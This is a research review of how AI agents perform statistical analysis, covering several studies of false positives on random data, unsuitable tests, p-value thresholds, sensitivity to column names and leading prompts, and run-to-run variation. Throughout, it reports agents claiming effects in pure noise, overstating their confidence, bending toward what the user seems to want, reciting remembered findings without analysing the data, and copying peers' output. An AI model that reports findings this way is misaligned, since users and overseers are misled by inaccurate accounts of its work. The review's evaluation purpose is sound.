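In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Kucharski simulated 100 people with random values for five demographic traits and six behaviours, then asked Claude Code whether the data held any interesting patterns. Claude Code reported that more educated people had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. When Kucharski remarked that it had compared a lot of things, the agent multiplied the p-value by the roughly 25 tests it had run, got 0.475 and withdrew the finding.

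A fresh session on the same file then reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001). This result would have survived a correction for 25 tests (0.0001 × 25 = 0.0025). It also conflicts with the first session, which had supposedly made every pairwise comparison and named education as the strongest finding. At least one session probably overlooked a comparison, made an error or used an unsuitable test. Multiple testing is therefore not the whole explanation, even though the demonstration seems to be only about that. Two sessions on one file can't show how often such failures happen.

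Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured how often agents report an effect when none exists. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. Its task was to build a model that would forecast later returns better than their historical average, but it could conclude that no model would. In 110 samples, none of the predictors had any connection to the returns. Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless reported that its model would beat the average in 34% of them, GPT-6.1 Sol in 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra in 44% and Qwen3-32B, a smaller model with public weights, in 35%. A conventional regression test, corrected for nine comparisons, gave a false positive in 8% of the same samples.

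These samples were unusually misleading. In the 80 for which Liu gives the figure, the best predictor was significant before correction 51% of the time, compared with 39% in a much larger simulation. An analyst who believed every uncorrected p-value below 0.05 would have been wrong in at least half of those 80. The agents were wrong 16% to 42% of the time, so they discounted some predictors that were significant by chance, though most agents discounted far too few.

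A false-positive rate is more informative alongside the rate at which the agent detects real effects. When Liu included a real predictor that explained 1% of the variance in returns, Terra reported an effect in 84% of samples, twice its rate on the 80 comparable null samples. Qwen3-32B reported one in 44% of samples with the predictor, compared with 40% of null samples. Its reports therefore carried almost no information about whether an effect was present, although its false-positive rate was no worse than Terra's.

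Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent to claim a win only if it would reject "no predictability" at the 5% level after accounting for every specification it had evaluated.

| | No effect: neutral | No effect: 5% rule | Real effect: neutral | Real effect: 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |
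| Corrected regression test | 8% | n/a | 56% | n/a |

The table shows how often each agent said yes. The neutral figures for Sol and Terra differ slightly from the earlier ones because they come from new runs, which Liu made alongside the runs with the rule. With the rule, 100 decisions on null data changed from yes to something else, and none changed to yes. The agents could evidently apply a strict standard but had not done so unprompted. Sol and Terra became too strict, finding only 6% and 15% of the real predictors. A conventional test strict enough to give only 1% false positives would still find about 25%.

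Under neutral instructions, the agents seem to have judged whether their model was likely to win rather than whether the effect was statistically significant. They also had to state the probability that their model would win, and in all 3,990 neutral, optimistic and sceptical runs of the three commercial agents, they said yes exactly when that probability was at least 50%. Someone placing a bet might reasonably use this standard, but it lets through more false positives than a 5% significance test. The agents also overestimated their chances of winning. After a yes, Opus's models won 41% of the time, compared with an average stated probability of 59%. Sol's won 48% of the time, compared with 69%, and Terra's 35%, compared with 66%.

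In the same experiment, the agents often correctly reported finding no effect. In the neutral runs shown in the table, Opus stopped and reported finding no predictability in 32 of the 110 null samples, Sol in 25 and Terra in 54. In most of the remaining samples, Opus and Sol submitted a model but predicted that it would lose. Terra seldom did this and usually either stopped or claimed a win.

Agents with less freedom make fewer false claims. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) took records from real databases, such as Amazon customers' purchases, and randomly labelled some as having received a treatment that did not exist. Eleven language models each analysed 240 of these experiments. They had ten rounds to revise how the analysis adjusted for each unit's history, saw the estimate and p-value each time, and then told a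 product team whether the effect was significant.

The agents reported a false effect in 11.1% of experiments. Their initial analyses, chosen before they had seen any results, would have done so in 7.5%, already slightly above 5%. Searching through other analyses therefore raised the rate by about half. The rates were probably low because the agents could change only the adjustment, and different adjustments tend to give similar estimates in a randomised experiment. Liu's agents, by contrast, could choose among eight predictors and any forecasting model.

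### The wrong test for the data

An agent can also interpret a p-value correctly and report every test, yet find an effect in noise because the test doesn't suit the data. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cancer genomics. The question was whether tumours with more mutations differ in purity, the share of cancer cells in a sample. A few extreme values made a linear regression highly significant. GPT-5.4 noticed them but ran the regression anyway and reported an association. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no association.

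The example comes from P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks that Miao, Mu and colleagues built from economics papers, cancer studies and biostatistics teaching materials. Each task has a hypothesis and a dataset but no suggested method. The agent chooses and runs a test, then reports a p-value and a decision at the 5% level. The testers compare these results with a reference analysis that experts have checked. The 222 hard tasks require more delicate methods or contain planted problems such as outliers and missing values.

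GPT-5.4 reached the wrong decision in 7.1% of attempts on the easy tasks and 41.7% on the hard ones, or about a quarter overall. These figures combine effects wrongly reported, effects missed and answers that the scoring program couldn't read, so they aren't false-positive rates. Unreadable answers probably account for much of the difference between models. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, was right in only 48% of attempts on the easy tasks, no better than chance, but got 86% of those tasks right at least once in three tries.

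The wrong statistical test can miss a real effect as easily as it can produce a false one. In one simulated training task from Miao, Mu and colleagues, a test that compares averages gives a p-value of 0.07, while the appropriate rank test gives 0.018.

P-Bench also has a stricter score, which requires a p-value close to the reference as well as the right decision. GPT-5.4 met it in only 30.5% of attempts on the hard tasks, so nearly half of its correct decisions there came with a p-value that wasn't close to the reference. This suggests that counting correct decisions alone overstates how often the agent did the analysis properly, though some of those analyses may still be valid because more than one method may be defensible.

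An agent that runs its code successfully can still fail through poor statistical judgement. Miao, Mu and colleagues examined one run per task for two small models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed mostly for operational reasons, which spoiled 44% of its runs, compared with 8.5% for a version trained on statistical tasks. Of the trained version's 213 remaining failures under the stricter score, 78 came from a badly specified model or study design and 65 from mishandled data problems. None was purely an error in computing the p-value.

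GPT-5.4's failure to act on outliers it had noticed has parallels elsewhere. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark on public scientific datasets, penalised agents for recognising a limitation but leaving it out of their conclusions, and for overcautiously rejecting sound data. Agents earned perfect scores in 60.8% of evaluations on checking data and 34.2% of those on verifying analyses.

### Treating 0.05 as a cliff

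A p-value of 0.049 and one of 0.051 provide practically the same evidence. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) tested whether language models treat them alike. The study put three multiple-choice questions to twelve models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all now old, changing only the p-value and repeating each version 100 times. The questions were about finished results and gave the models no data to analyse.

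In one question, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, and the model had to say whether a new patient would be more likely to recover on A. McShane and colleagues argue that the answer is yes at every p-value they used. If nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that A is better is about

1 − p/2,

which is 97.55% at p = 0.049 and 97.45% at p = 0.051. Yet nearly all the models chose A much more often just below 0.05 than just above it. Some statisticians would defend "cannot be determined" as an answer to this question, but they would have to defend it on both sides of the line.

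Another question asked only which of two groups of patients had lived longer on average, and gave the averages as 8.2 and 7.5 months. Without a reminder that the question concerned only the patients in the study, Claude 3 Sonnet answered in about half of its trials that the groups did not differ. Quoting the American Statistical Association's advice against relying on a p-value threshold did not help, and sometimes seemed to make the answers worse. A later reasoning model, o3-mini, also changed its answers when the p-value crossed 0.05 on two of the three questions.

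Treating any p-value below 0.05 as an established effect would explain part of what happened on the shuffled data, because an agent with this habit will report an effect when one of sixteen p-values is low by chance. The habit can't explain the affairs run, where it would have led the agent to report no effect immediately. A sharp threshold can also be useful, which McShane and colleagues' questions don't test. In Liu's experiment, specifying one removed nearly all the false positives but led to many missed effects.

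### Which causes have experiments behind them

The evidence is strongest for search and for the lack of a stated standard of proof, because He and colleagues varied search, and Liu varied whether a standard was stated, while keeping the model the same. Neither fully explains the false reports. GPT-5.2-Codex was told to say no without statistical evidence, and it still produced the affairs answer. Liu's instruction may have worked better because it was more specific or because his agents were newer.

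Experiments also support the idea that agents report effects more often when the prompt implies that one exists. In a separate set of samples, some with a real predictor and some without, Liu told the agents that earlier research indicated a genuine signal. Opus's share of positive conclusions rose from 46% to 61%, and the shares for the other two commercial agents also rose. The added statement increased positive conclusions even on samples with no real predictor. Kucharski's request for interesting patterns may have worked similarly, but he didn't test a neutral wording for comparison.

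Agents may report effects in noise because training rewards them for pleasing users with a finding, but this is so far a conjecture. Kucharski calls such agents "user-pleasing", which is plausible, but testing the explanation would require comparing versions of one model that differ only in this part of their training. In Liu's results, Sol became so cautious when the instructions demanded strict evidence that it missed nearly every real predictor. This suggests that any tendency to please is more like compliance with whatever the user seems to want than a fixed preference for reporting effects.

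McShane and colleagues suggest that models learned to misread p-values from human writing, which is full of the same mistakes. Researchers gave similar answers to the same three questions in earlier studies, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Agents' ability to produce plausible explanations may also contribute. In Kucharski's second session, the agent explained patterns in random numbers by suggesting that men might undercount their leisure activities and that older people with more screen time might be more engaged. Such explanations probably make a false finding more convincing to a reader, but whether they also make the agent more likely to accept it is unknown. This could be tested on null data by having the agent give a score before writing any explanation in some runs and afterwards in others, then comparing the scores.

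## Which incidental features of the input change an agent's conclusion?

If an agent's answer changes with column names, irrelevant extra columns or a remark before the question, the agent is relying partly on something other than the data. This leads to false optimism when the feature makes the agent more likely to report an effect. In other cases it hides a real effect, or just makes the answer harder to predict.

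### Names, extra columns and leading sentences

Rewolinski and colleagues chose each of their five changes to expose a particular weakness. Generic column names such as "feature1" remove a cue that might prompt a familiar answer. Swapping the existing names adds false cues. For example, a column labelled as reading scores might hold enrolment figures.

Irrelevant columns should make almost no difference to a sound analysis. If an agent adds ten columns of noise as control variables in a regression on 420 districts, the estimate will barely move and its standard error will grow by about 1%. But if the agent starts testing the new columns for effects, each extra test adds a chance of a false positive.

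The leading sentences test for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user. One gives the answer as yes and the other as no, so a sycophantic agent's answers would be higher on average after the first than after the second.

To see how much the type of change mattered, Rewolinski and colleagues calculated the share of the variance in scores that it explained, known as eta-squared:

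η² = Σ n_k (ȳ_k − ȳ)² / Σ (y_i − ȳ)²

Here y_i is the score from one run, ȳ is the overall average, ȳ_k is the average for one type of change, and n_k is the number of runs with that change. η² is 0 if the five averages are identical and 1 if the type of change completely determines the score. It was below 0.06 on each of the 11 datasets and about 0.025 for all of them together. Chance alone would give similar values, because the averages of five groups of 20 runs would differ slightly even if the type of change made no difference, and η² would then be 4/99, or about 0.04, on average.

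However, η² doesn't capture any effect that all five changes share, because every run involved one of them and η² measures only the differences between them. If all five had raised the scores by ten points, η² would still be zero.

A value of 0.06 is also compatible with a noticeable effect on questions where the scores vary widely. At that value, the averages for two types of change can differ by up to 0.77 standard deviations. That is less than 3 points on the question about instructors' beauty but about 15 points on the one about class sizes, where the agent could have averaged 63 after the confident yes and 48 after the confident no.

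The mortgage question may be an exception to the 6% limit. When Rewolinski and colleagues measured how often the Yes check passes by mistake, they tested one version that kept the five types of change separate and another that mixed them. On the mortgage data, the separated version wrongly passed 6.9% of the simulated batches and the mixed version 2.3%. If the type of change explained only 6% of the variance (η² = 0.06), these rates should differ by only about one percentage point. By a rough calculation, it would have to explain around a third of the variance to produce a gap this wide. The two results are hard to reconcile unless they come from different sets of runs, so it is unclear whether a name or a leading sentence helped to produce the agent's marginal yes on mortgages.

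### More scatter, but no consistent direction

The experiment on individual steps of the analysis did include untouched files. It used a different agent program, which came with the BLADE benchmark. For each of ten datasets, the agent completed five runs on the untouched file and five with each type of change. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, then rated the similarity of each pair of runs from 1 to 5 at four steps: the main variables, the control variables, the model and the conclusion. Rewolinski and colleagues measured disruption as the absolute difference between a pair's rating and the average rating among the untouched runs.

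The conclusion was the least stable step, and swapping names tended to disrupt it more than any other change did. The main variables changed least, probably because the question usually determines them.

This result is compatible with a small η². Suppose an agent's two runs score 45 and 55 on an untouched file, then 30 and 70 on a copy with swapped names. Both pairs average 50, so the type of change explains none of the variance in the scores. But the runs' answers are much further apart on the copy, by 40 points instead of 10.

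Rewolinski and colleagues checked whether the changes shifted the agent's output in a consistent direction by comparing the changed runs with each other and with the unchanged runs. If swapped names had steered the agent towards one particular alternative analysis, the changed runs would have resembled each other but differed from the unchanged ones. The two comparisons showed nearly the same pattern, so the changes apparently made the output less predictable without steering it towards any particular result. The extra variation still raises the chance that someone who runs an agent only once will get an unusually high score.

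The disruption measure probably overstates the effect of the changes because it includes ordinary variation between runs. For example, if three pairs of untouched runs have ratings of 3, 4 and 5, their average distance from their mean is already 0.67. The ranking of the changes is therefore more informative than the absolute size of their measured effects.

Swapped names seem to have affected GPT-5.2-Codex much less, at least where the data gave a clear answer. On the beauty question, its 100 scores averaged 69.9 with a standard deviation of 3.5. With so little spread, the 20 runs with swapped names must have averaged at least about 63. An agent that relied on the false names would usually have compared the wrong columns, so GPT-5.2-Codex must have identified the columns correctly most of the time, from their descriptions or values.

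### The order of a list

Users often give an agent a list to choose from, such as datasets or performance metrics. An order effect occurs when the agent's choice depends on an item's position in the list. A tester can detect it by shuffling the list before every run and counting how often the agent picks the first item. With five items, an agent that ignores order will pick the first one 20% of the time, whatever its preferences, because each item is equally likely to come first. In 100 runs, the standard error of that count is 4, so 35 first-place picks would be strong evidence of an order effect.

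A preference for early items leads to optimistic conclusions only if the list happens to put the most favourable options first, such as the datasets on which a method performs best. The evidence for order effects comes from a 2025 study by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, who tested AI systems that carry out whole machine-learning projects. Rewolinski and colleagues did not vary order.

### Remembered findings

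An agent given a famous dataset may report what it remembers. In the pilot runs, agents recited published findings instead of analysing the file. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) examines how often something similar happens in biology. It has 97 projects built from published studies and real data, with 662 graded steps. Twelve models worked through the projects without internet access, and the best averaged 0.57 out of 1 when given no feedback.

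To find out why agents failed, Shaked and Nagisetty took 150 of the steps and collected every attempt that scored below 0.7. They had Claude Opus 5 describe each failure without mentioning the specific genes or diseases, then used a clustering algorithm to group similar descriptions. This produced 12 recurring kinds of failure, which covered 42% of the failed attempts. Most of the others were too unusual to form a group.

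In two of the 12, agents relied on prior knowledge instead of the data. Some computed a list of genes and then added well-known ones from memory, although the dataset did not support them. Others never opened the data and gave the textbook answer to a question about what this particular dataset showed.

These two kinds made up between 3% and 15% of the grouped failures, depending on the model and the software that ran it. Fewer than half of all failures were grouped, so the two kinds made up perhaps 1% to 6% of the total. Grok 4.3 was an exception because writing the answer from memory accounted for half of its grouped failures, compared with at most 7% for any other model.

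The figures probably understate how much the agents relied on prior knowledge, because Shaked and Nagisetty put some related behaviour in other categories. For example, some agents tested only candidate genes that they had listed themselves. Every number they reported came from the data, but their answer could not include a gene they had not thought of. Other agents relied directly on labels, picking genes by matching keywords in the gene names instead of running the required statistical test.

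The analysis also covered only failed attempts. The correct answers came from published papers, so an agent that remembered a paper's result could pass the step without doing the work, and the sample would not include that attempt. No human reviewers checked how Claude Opus 5 described the failures, so the exact shares are uncertain.

### When a column does not mean what its name suggests

An agent can analyse the data and still be wrong because it has guessed what a column means. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to convert eight sets of mouse brain recordings into a common format, so that a simple program could learn to predict the animals' behaviour from their brain activity. Each agent had the original paper, the data and the published code, and attempted each dataset three times. Two human evaluators rated 1,236 of the agents' decisions.

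In early trials, the agents often guessed the meaning of a column from its name and skipped basic checks. Zhang and Branson therefore wrote instructions that required the agents to document the data and compare it with the paper and the code before converting anything. The agents still made mistakes of this kind.

One dataset recorded each mouse's choice as −1 or +1, with +1 meaning left, the opposite of the usual convention. All three Codex runs found this rule in the dataset's own software and applied it correctly. All three Claude Code runs assumed that +1 meant right, and one stated this assumption in a code comment. Prediction accuracy wouldn't reveal the error, because a program can learn to predict swapped labels just as easily, but any conclusion about which side the mice preferred would be backwards.

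Another dataset had columns called "R" and "L". Four of the six runs took "R" to mean that the mouse had licked to the right, when it meant that the mouse was supposed to lick to the right. The two meanings coincide whenever the mouse responds correctly, so most of the labels may have looked sensible. Predictions based on the four faulty versions scored slightly higher than those based on the human experts' version, though the latter also had to include an extra category for missing data.

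In a third case, a misread name could lead directly to false optimism. Some microscopes recorded up to eight layers of the brain at once, and the file gave each layer its own "experiment" number and the whole recording a single "session" number. In all six runs, the code treated every experiment as a separate session, even though the run's own notes explained the difference. If an analyst then counted eight simultaneous layers as independent recordings when they carried much the same information, the standard error would be too small by a factor of up to √8, or about 2.8. An estimate only one true standard error from zero would then look highly significant.

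Zhang and Branson did not run such a test, and many misreadings would weaken or reverse an effect. They later tried newer models and revised the instructions to address the mistakes they had observed. Claude Opus 5 averaged 91% on the individual decisions, but no combination of model and instructions eliminated errors from the complete conversions.

### Separating memory from analysis

To tell whether an agent is analysing the data or relying on memory, a tester can change what the data show while leaving the topic recognisable. The agent's conclusion should change if it is analysing the data and stay the same if it is relying on memory.

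| Version of the school file | Agent that analyses the data | Agent that recites the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes |
| All columns shuffled | No | Yes |
| Class-size effect reversed | No | Yes |
| Names and descriptions removed, question disguised | Yes | Cannot tell |

The Overlap check rules out pure recitation by GPT-5.2-Codex on several questions, including those about beauty and tooth loss, where its scores on real and shuffled data barely overlapped.

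Reversing the effect would be a more demanding test, because the file would still contain realistic relationships and a clear answer. In the school data, one extra student per teacher goes with a score 1.10 points lower when the analyst controls for the share of English learners. A tester could add 2.20 points to each district's score for every student per teacher:

new score = old score + 2.20 × (student-teacher ratio)

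The same regression would now give +1.10 instead of −1.10, with the same p-value and the same estimate for English learners. An agent that bases its answer on the data should change it, while one that relies on the literature would tend to keep answering yes or explain the result away.

Making column names anonymous is a weaker test of whether an agent relies on its memory of a dataset than it seems. In the version that Rewolinski and colleagues used, the agent still had the research question and a description of each column. A file of 420 Californian districts with reading and maths scores is easy to recognise from those alone. Hiding the topic properly means disguising the question and descriptions too, but that removes information the agent needs to choose a sensible analysis. If its answer then gets worse, the cause could be either the missing information or the agent no longer recognising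 the dataset.

Data collected after the agent's model was trained avoids this trade-off, since the agent cannot have seen the results. But the agent can still know what earlier studies of the same topic found, and new datasets may be harder for unrelated reasons. Keeping projects private helps only partly. Shaked and Nagisetty do so for 94 of their 97 projects, but the papers behind those projects are already public.

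### When a language model also writes the labels

In all of these cases, the model worked with existing data. Social scientists also use language models to create data, for example by having a model label thousands of tweets as supporting or opposing a policy. An agent could do both the labelling and the analysis in a single run. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt would then affect the data themselves, before any statistical test.

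Labelling errors do the most harm when they differ between the groups under comparison. Suppose that 30% of the sentences in both Conservative and Labour manifestos are economically right-wing, and that a model recognises 90% of these. It also wrongly labels some of the other sentences as right-wing: 5% of those from Labour and 15% of those from the Conservatives, perhaps because it associates the party's vocabulary with the right. The labelled shares are

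Labour: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 30.5%

Conservative: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 37.5%

With 1,000 sentences from each party, this difference has a p-value of about 0.001, even though the true difference is zero. If the model mislabelled both parties' sentences at the same rates, the labelled shares would be equal, and any real difference would look smaller than it is.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this kind of error changes a conclusion. "LLM hacking" means reaching a false conclusion because of how someone set up the labelling model, whether on purpose or by accident. The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science and wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. Eighteen models labelled the texts, with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. For each hypothesis,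 the researchers ran one regression on the human labels and another on each set of model labels, then checked whether both led to the same conclusion at the 5% significance level.

| Source of labels | False effect | Missed effect | Reversed effect | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
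| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The "false effect" column covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two columns cover those where the labels did show one. The overall risk is the sum of the three rates divided by two. This gives the two kinds of hypothesis equal weight, so the overall risk is not quite the share of all hypotheses that led to a wrong conclusion.

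GPT-4o's labels produced more than three times as many false effects as random labels. Random errors are usually unrelated to the groups being compared, but a model's errors may vary with the topic, author or choice of words. On one task, some sets of labels led to the wrong conclusion half the time even though they scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure.

Some of these "false effects" are near misses. If the human labels gave a p-value of 0.06 and the model's gave 0.04, Baumann and colleagues count an error, though they acknowledge that the human result is itself only an estimate. False effects were most common in such borderline cases, at close to 70%, but they also found substantial error rates far from the significance threshold.

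The most extreme figures show what someone could get by deliberately searching through combinations of model and prompt. They could find a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses that had none, hide a real difference in 98% of cases, and reverse it in 68%. With 18 models and at least five prompts, they would have at least 90 combinations to try. Using only the seven best models, Baumann and colleagues could still produce a false effect for 70% of the hypotheses.

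Broad differences in prompt style had little to do with the risk of error. Whether a prompt included examples, or was detailed rather than brief, accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance, which was itself only 15% of the total. Rewording a prompt could still change a model's labels considerably. The pattern was similar for column names and leading sentences, where the type of change predicted little but individual answers still changed.

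All 18 models are now old, and larger models made fewer errors, so current ones may do better. But the gains shrank as models grew. Within the Llama family, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut the overall risk from 50% to 37%, and going to 70 billion cut it only to 32%. Using just 100 human labels and no model labels worked surprisingly well for avoiding false effects, bringing their rate down to around 10%.

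### Context that an analyst should use

An agent that ignored names and background knowledge would analyze data poorly. In the school data, for example, an agent can decide whether to control for spending per student only from what the columns mean, so it would have to guess if it saw just the name "feature6".

The agents made mistakes with the neuroscience data when they used names without checking them. Successful runs avoided these mistakes by using more context, comparing a column with the published code or with related columns. Zhang and Branson therefore advise researchers who share data to choose unambiguous names and include working analysis code.

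Context is most clearly legitimate when it helps an agent choose an analysis, and riskier when it influences how the agent interprets the result. A tester could check for that influence by showing an agent the same finished table of estimates and p-values under two sets of labels, one about class sizes and one generic. Any difference in the answers would have to come from the labels.

Even that difference might be reasonable, because a surprising claim should require stronger evidence than a well-established one. But if an agent mixes its prior beliefs into the answer without saying so, the reader may count the same knowledge twice. Suppose earlier research puts the odds that smaller classes help at 4 to 1, and the new data double them to 8 to 1. If the agent reports 8 to 1 as the strength of the new evidence alone, a reader who knows the earlier research will multiply by 4 again and arrive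 at 32 to 1, or 97% confidence instead of the correct 89%.

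## How much does the answer vary when the same analysis is run again?

An agent's answer can change even when its input stays the same. A language model picks each word partly at random, so two runs can measure an outcome in different ways and reach different conclusions.

### When many people analyse one dataset

Human analysts also reach different conclusions from the same data. Bertran and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which 29 teams used the same soccer records to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In a 2022 study of immigration and support for welfare, 73 teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Gao and Xiao (2026) note in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* that observable characteristics of those teams explained only 4% of the variation in their results.

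In a larger study published in 2024, the economist Albert Menkveld and his colleagues gave 164 finance teams 720 million trades in futures on a European share index, along with six hypotheses about how the market had changed. They used the term nonstandard error for the variation in estimates when different analysts use the same data. The standard error, by contrast, describes how much an estimate would vary if one analyst repeated the same analysis on new data. The usual measure of nonstandard error is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates. In this study, it was about as large as the standard error of a single estimate.

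### 150 agents and seven billion rows

Gao and Xiao followed the design of the finance study with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. Each agent received ten years of trades and quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. For each of six aspects of the market, the agent had to choose a measure, estimate its average change per year, and test whether that change differed from zero. The agents worked in sealed workspaces because some had found and copied each other's output in trial runs. The median agent took 53 minutes and cost $3.17.

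Each agent then revised its report twice, first after receiving AI reviews and then after reading the five top-rated reports. The table gives the nonstandard error at each stage, in percentage points per year.

| Aspect of the market | Median change per year, working alone | Working alone | After AI review | After top-rated reports | Most influential choice (share of initial variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
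| Efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 | Signed or absolute values (17%) |
| Quoted bid-ask spread | −6.21% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 | Logarithms or plain values (88%) |
| Realised bid-ask spread | +4.75% | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 | Weighting of trades (14%) |
| Trading volume | +5.84% | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares (95%) |
| Volatility | +3.08% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 | Logarithms or plain values (21%) |
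| Price impact | −10.31% | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 | Type of measure (62%) |

Agents disagreed most about trading volume. Ninety measured it in dollars and found that it grew by about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it shrank by about 4.6% a year. Both answers are correct because the share price rose steeply over the decade, so more money changed hands even though fewer shares did. Agents that made the same choice hardly differed, with nonstandard errors of 0.25 points for dollars and 0.11 for shares. According to *When AI Analysts Disagree*, the expanded version of the study from November 2026, all 150 volume estimates were statistically significant, so readers could not tell from the p-values that another reasonable measure would reverse the answer.

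The direction of the trend in market efficiency could depend on how agents used autocorrelation, the correlation between one return and the next. Many agents measured it because past returns do not predict future ones in an efficient market. Some tracked its value and others its distance from zero. If autocorrelation moves from 0.02 to −0.04, its value falls but its distance from zero doubles. The median trend was −0.6% a year for the value and +1.6% a year for the distance from zero.

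The instructions defined the quoted bid-ask spread exactly, as the difference between the lowest selling price and the highest buying price. All 150 agents found that it had narrowed. Their estimates varied very little, and whether an agent used logarithms explained 88% of that variance.

The November version also compares the nonstandard errors with the median agent's standard error. The nonstandard errors were between 0.6 and 15 times as large, and more than three times as large on four of the six questions. On those four, a reader with one report and its standard error would badly underestimate how much the answer could change on a rerun. The nonstandard error can also be small when agents disagree, because it depends only on the middle half of their estimates. Of the 50 Opus agents, 40 measured volume in dollars and 10 measured it in shares, and the two groups found opposite trends. The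 middle half of the estimates would all come from the dollar group, so the nonstandard error would be tiny.

Gao and Xiao trace much of the disagreement to vague questions, and telling agents to use dollars would have removed the split on volume. But agents can disagree even when the question is precise. Bertran and colleagues told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. On a question about television news and political ideology, the estimates still ranged from negative to positive, even among runs that passed the audit. Those runs came from four models with different instructions, so they probably varied more than repeated runs of a single agent would. Specifying the method as well helped more. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the 29 soccer teams, the estimates clustered around that team's own result.

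### Peer review and imitation

In the first revision, each agent received one review from Sonnet and one from Opus. In response, 42% of the agents changed a measure, and 44% changed an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year. The nonstandard errors barely changed, because the reviews raised different points with different agents and the agents' changes had no common direction.

The March version of the study describes movements towards and away from the median as roughly balanced on three of the questions. The November version pools all six questions and finds that 28% of estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it. If anything, then, the reviews moved the agents' estimates slightly further apart.

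The top-rated reports had a much larger effect. For price impact, four of the five reports used the same measure, and 58 of the 60 agents that had been using the main alternative switched to the one in those reports. For volume, two reports used dollars, two used shares and one used the number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 agents kept their original measure, but the nonstandard error was the same as before.

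Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the reports rather than weighing their arguments, and in the November version they describe the result as agreement on "whom to copy". The swap on volume supports this, since the same five reports can hardly have given one group good reasons to prefer shares and the other good reasons to prefer dollars. However, all the agents were told to submit another revised version, so some may have switched just to have something to revise. The experiment had no comparison group that revised a second time without seeing the reports.

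Imitation could also increase disagreement. On efficiency, 62 of the 87 agents using autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, which compares price movements over longer and shorter periods. Some then used signed values and found a trend of about +5.5% a year, while others used absolute values and found almost none. On volatility, the share of agents that adjusted separately for the unusual years 2020 and 2022 rose from 1% to 96%. The median estimate fell from about 3.1% a year to about 0.2% for agents using plain values and 1.2% for those using logarithms, a much larger change than the original disagreement.

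### Humans and agents on red cards

Rewolinski and colleagues compared human and agent answers to the soccer question. Three data scientists read the 29 human reports and scored each conclusion on the agent's scale from 0 to 100. Based on the average score, 76% of the human conclusions counted as yes, compared with 86% of those from 100 runs of GPT-5.2-Codex. With only 29 human reports, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2). The comparison is also slightly uneven because the agent scored its own conclusions and its runs included the altered column names and leading statements.

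The two sets of scores had different shapes. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agent's formed two tight clusters, around 70 and around 40. If 86% of the runs had scored exactly 70 and 14% exactly 40, the standard deviation would have been

30 × √(0.86 × 0.14) ≈ 10.4,

which is close to the measured 9.8. Nearly all the variation therefore came from whether a run ended in a moderate yes or a weak no. The agent's average of 64 describes neither kind of run well, and two runs picked at random would give opposite answers about a quarter of the time.

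Even researchers who study this kind of variation may use only one run. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) uses agents to map alternative analyses of published papers, but it uses a single run per paper, so it can't measure how much its results would change on a repeat.

### How selection turns variation into optimism

Choosing which run to report based on its answer makes conclusions too optimistic, but variation between runs does not do so on its own. If an agent's errors favour the claim as often as they count against it, someone who reads one run at random has no particular reason to expect an error in the claim's favour.

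Suppose an agent says yes in one run out of five on a question where the right answer is no. The chance that ten runs include at least one yes is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

If each run has a 20% chance of answering yes, three runs have a 49% chance of producing at least one yes. A user who reports only that yes makes the claim look well supported. A full report of ten runs would typically show two yeses and eight noes, and few readers would conclude from it that the answer is yes.

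This calculation assumes that the one-in-five rate applies to this file and question. An agent could also reach 20% overall by always saying yes on one question in five and never on the others. Rerunning it would then never change an answer, so the chance of getting a yes on a randomly chosen question would stay at 20% after any number of runs. A tester can tell these cases apart only by repeating the same question, because one run on each of many questions gives 20% in both cases.

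Selection affects scores in the same way. The highest of ten values drawn from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. On shuffled copies of the data about children's copying, GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 31.9 with a standard deviation of 19.7. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, the best of ten runs would average

31.9 + 1.54 × 19.7 ≈ 62,

which is a yes on pure noise. On the real hurricane data, where the scores averaged 27.6 and varied much less, the best of ten would be only about 41, still a no. Selection does the most harm where the agent is least consistent.

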